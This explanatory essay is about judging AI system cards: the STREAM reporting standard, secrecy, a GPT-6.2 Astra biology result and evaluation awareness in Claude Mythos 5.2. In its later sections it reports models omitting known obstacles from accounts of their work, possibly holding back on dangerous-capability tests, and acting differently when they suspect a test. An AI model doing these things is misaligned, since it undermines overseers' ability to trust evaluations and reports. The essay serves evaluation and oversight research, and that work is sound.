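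Even when the database lists two parties' scores for the same model, the match may be wrong. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of the names their software had matched and found that it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The database lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on one benchmark, but Meta released that model in several sizes, so the two testers may have tested different ones.

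System cards contain far more than these records, including unfavourable results. Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the extra safeguards that customers get, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Such admissions count in a card's favour, but a reader can't use them to judge tests that the card doesn't mention.

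### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a system card should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers only benchmarks, though they think extending it to areas such as hacking would be fairly easy.

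Under STREAM, a report should explain which threat each test relates to, give a sample question and answer, and state before its conclusions what score would rule the danger in or out. It should also give the number of questions and the scoring method. If people graded the answers, the report should describe the graders and how much they agreed. If a model graded them, the report should name the model and state whether anyone compared its grades with another grader's. The report should identify the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation methods. It should give the scores with a margin of uncertainty, the number of runs, and either a human baseline or a reason for omitting one.

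The last group of requirements covers how the developer drew its conclusion from the scores. The report should include what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered this beforehand. It should also include a prediction of how models will do in the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them. Few of these facts would appear in a table of scores. A conclusion deserves less trust if staff reached it in two days over a colleague's objection than if they took a month and no one objected.

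McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. OpenAI evaluated its o3 model with a published test on laboratory protocols, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless OpenAI documents the change.

An outsider can use the standard to grade a card item by item. The paper's example grades a stylised report, so it shows how the method works but not how real cards would score. As with the risk-of-bias tools, a poor test can still get high marks under STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that it measures only the quality of the reporting, so a card could score well by thoroughly describing a test of 50 easy questions.

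### Security and trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object to full disclosure, because a published weapons test might help an attacker and a competitor could copy a well-described harness. STREAM recommends leaving sensitive details out of the card, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and printing a statement from that body. Several of its authors work for METR and SecureBio, which test models for dangerous abilities, so they are recommending a role that organisations like their own could fill. It's still a sensible compromise, provided that the developer can't choose whichever body is likely to be most lenient.

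Outside investigators also leave things out of what they publish. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

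The need for secrecy can therefore justify withholding the questions in a weapons test and the code of a harness. It can't easily justify withholding the number of questions, the number of attempts, how often graders agreed or who paid the reviewer, because an attacker learns nothing from a statement such as "three graders agreed on 80% of the answers". Most of the acceptable answers in the table are similarly harmless to disclose.

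Cotra points out that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests. Readers can tell from the change that the company has become more worried, but it's hard to think of a test result that would prove either phrase wrong, even with more detail about the tests.

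### A capability result: GPT-6.2 Astra and biology

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical", a more serious rating, for hacking. A low score makes the developer look good in tests like these, so the most important question is whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

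The result passes several checks. The card lists the tests for a High rating separately from those for a Critical one, and puts other tests under "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results bear on the rating. Outside testing also supports the scores. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests the biosecurity group ran from 26 October, when it got access, to 13 November. SecureBio also tested an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards, so refusals can't have hidden what the model was able to do. It found that the model was better than earlier ones in some areas and worse in others, with no distinct step up. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's own results as slightly lower on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical.

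SecureBio's work also shows why it's worth checking which version of a model was tested. One of its tests consists of requests for help with evading screening. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A report could truthfully have said that the model nearly always complied or that it always refused, depending on the variant and the date.

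SecureBio calls its assessment independent, but a reader can't tell from that word alone who paid for the work or whether OpenAI could ask for cuts. The reader also can't tell from the list of tests in a finished card whether OpenAI chose them, and the scores that would count as Critical, before it saw the results.

The most serious doubt is whether the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have held back on the biology questions. A deliberately wrong answer gets the same mark as a mistake made through lack of knowledge. Removing the safeguards doesn't solve this, because a model could hold back without refusing anything.

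None of this amounts to a clear failure, unlike setting the same model's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 beside a rival's score from the standard harness.

### A safety result: Mythos 5.2 and the awareness of being tested

Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which were released on 9 November and are the same model with different safeguards. One of its safety results is how often the model recognises a test and acts on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from a set of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with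 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic's evaluation does well on several of the questions a reader can ask. Anthropic defined the measure, stated the threshold and gave results for three earlier models on the same scale. It also published a result that makes its other safety tests look less reliable, which it had no commercial reason to do.

The exact level is harder to establish because the measured figure depends on the judge's mistakes. If the judge caught 90% of the transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, a measured share of 43% would mean a true share of 33%. If it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 5%, the true share would be 69%. The rise since earlier models is more trustworthy than the level, provided that the judge made the same kinds of mistake with each model. Outsiders can't easily check the level or the rise,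 since they would need access to the model's internal states. The card has a section on METR's tests, but it covers capabilities, according to the section list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

According to cheema, the card's more important failing is that it gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual to pass it, or worse because nothing real seems to be at stake. Suppose the model misbehaved in ten out of 1,000 transcripts, and the 43% is accurate. It then acted on a suspicion in 430 transcripts and not in the other 570. If all ten cases were among the 570, the model misbehaved in 1.8% of those transcripts, nearly twice the overall rate of 1%. If all ten were among the 430, the rate in the 570 was zero.

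Anthropic could narrow this range by reporting misbehaviour separately for the two groups. The comparison would be imperfect because the scenarios that look most like tests may also differ in how strongly they encourage misbehaviour. But the company has already scored every transcript for awareness, so the extra work would be small.
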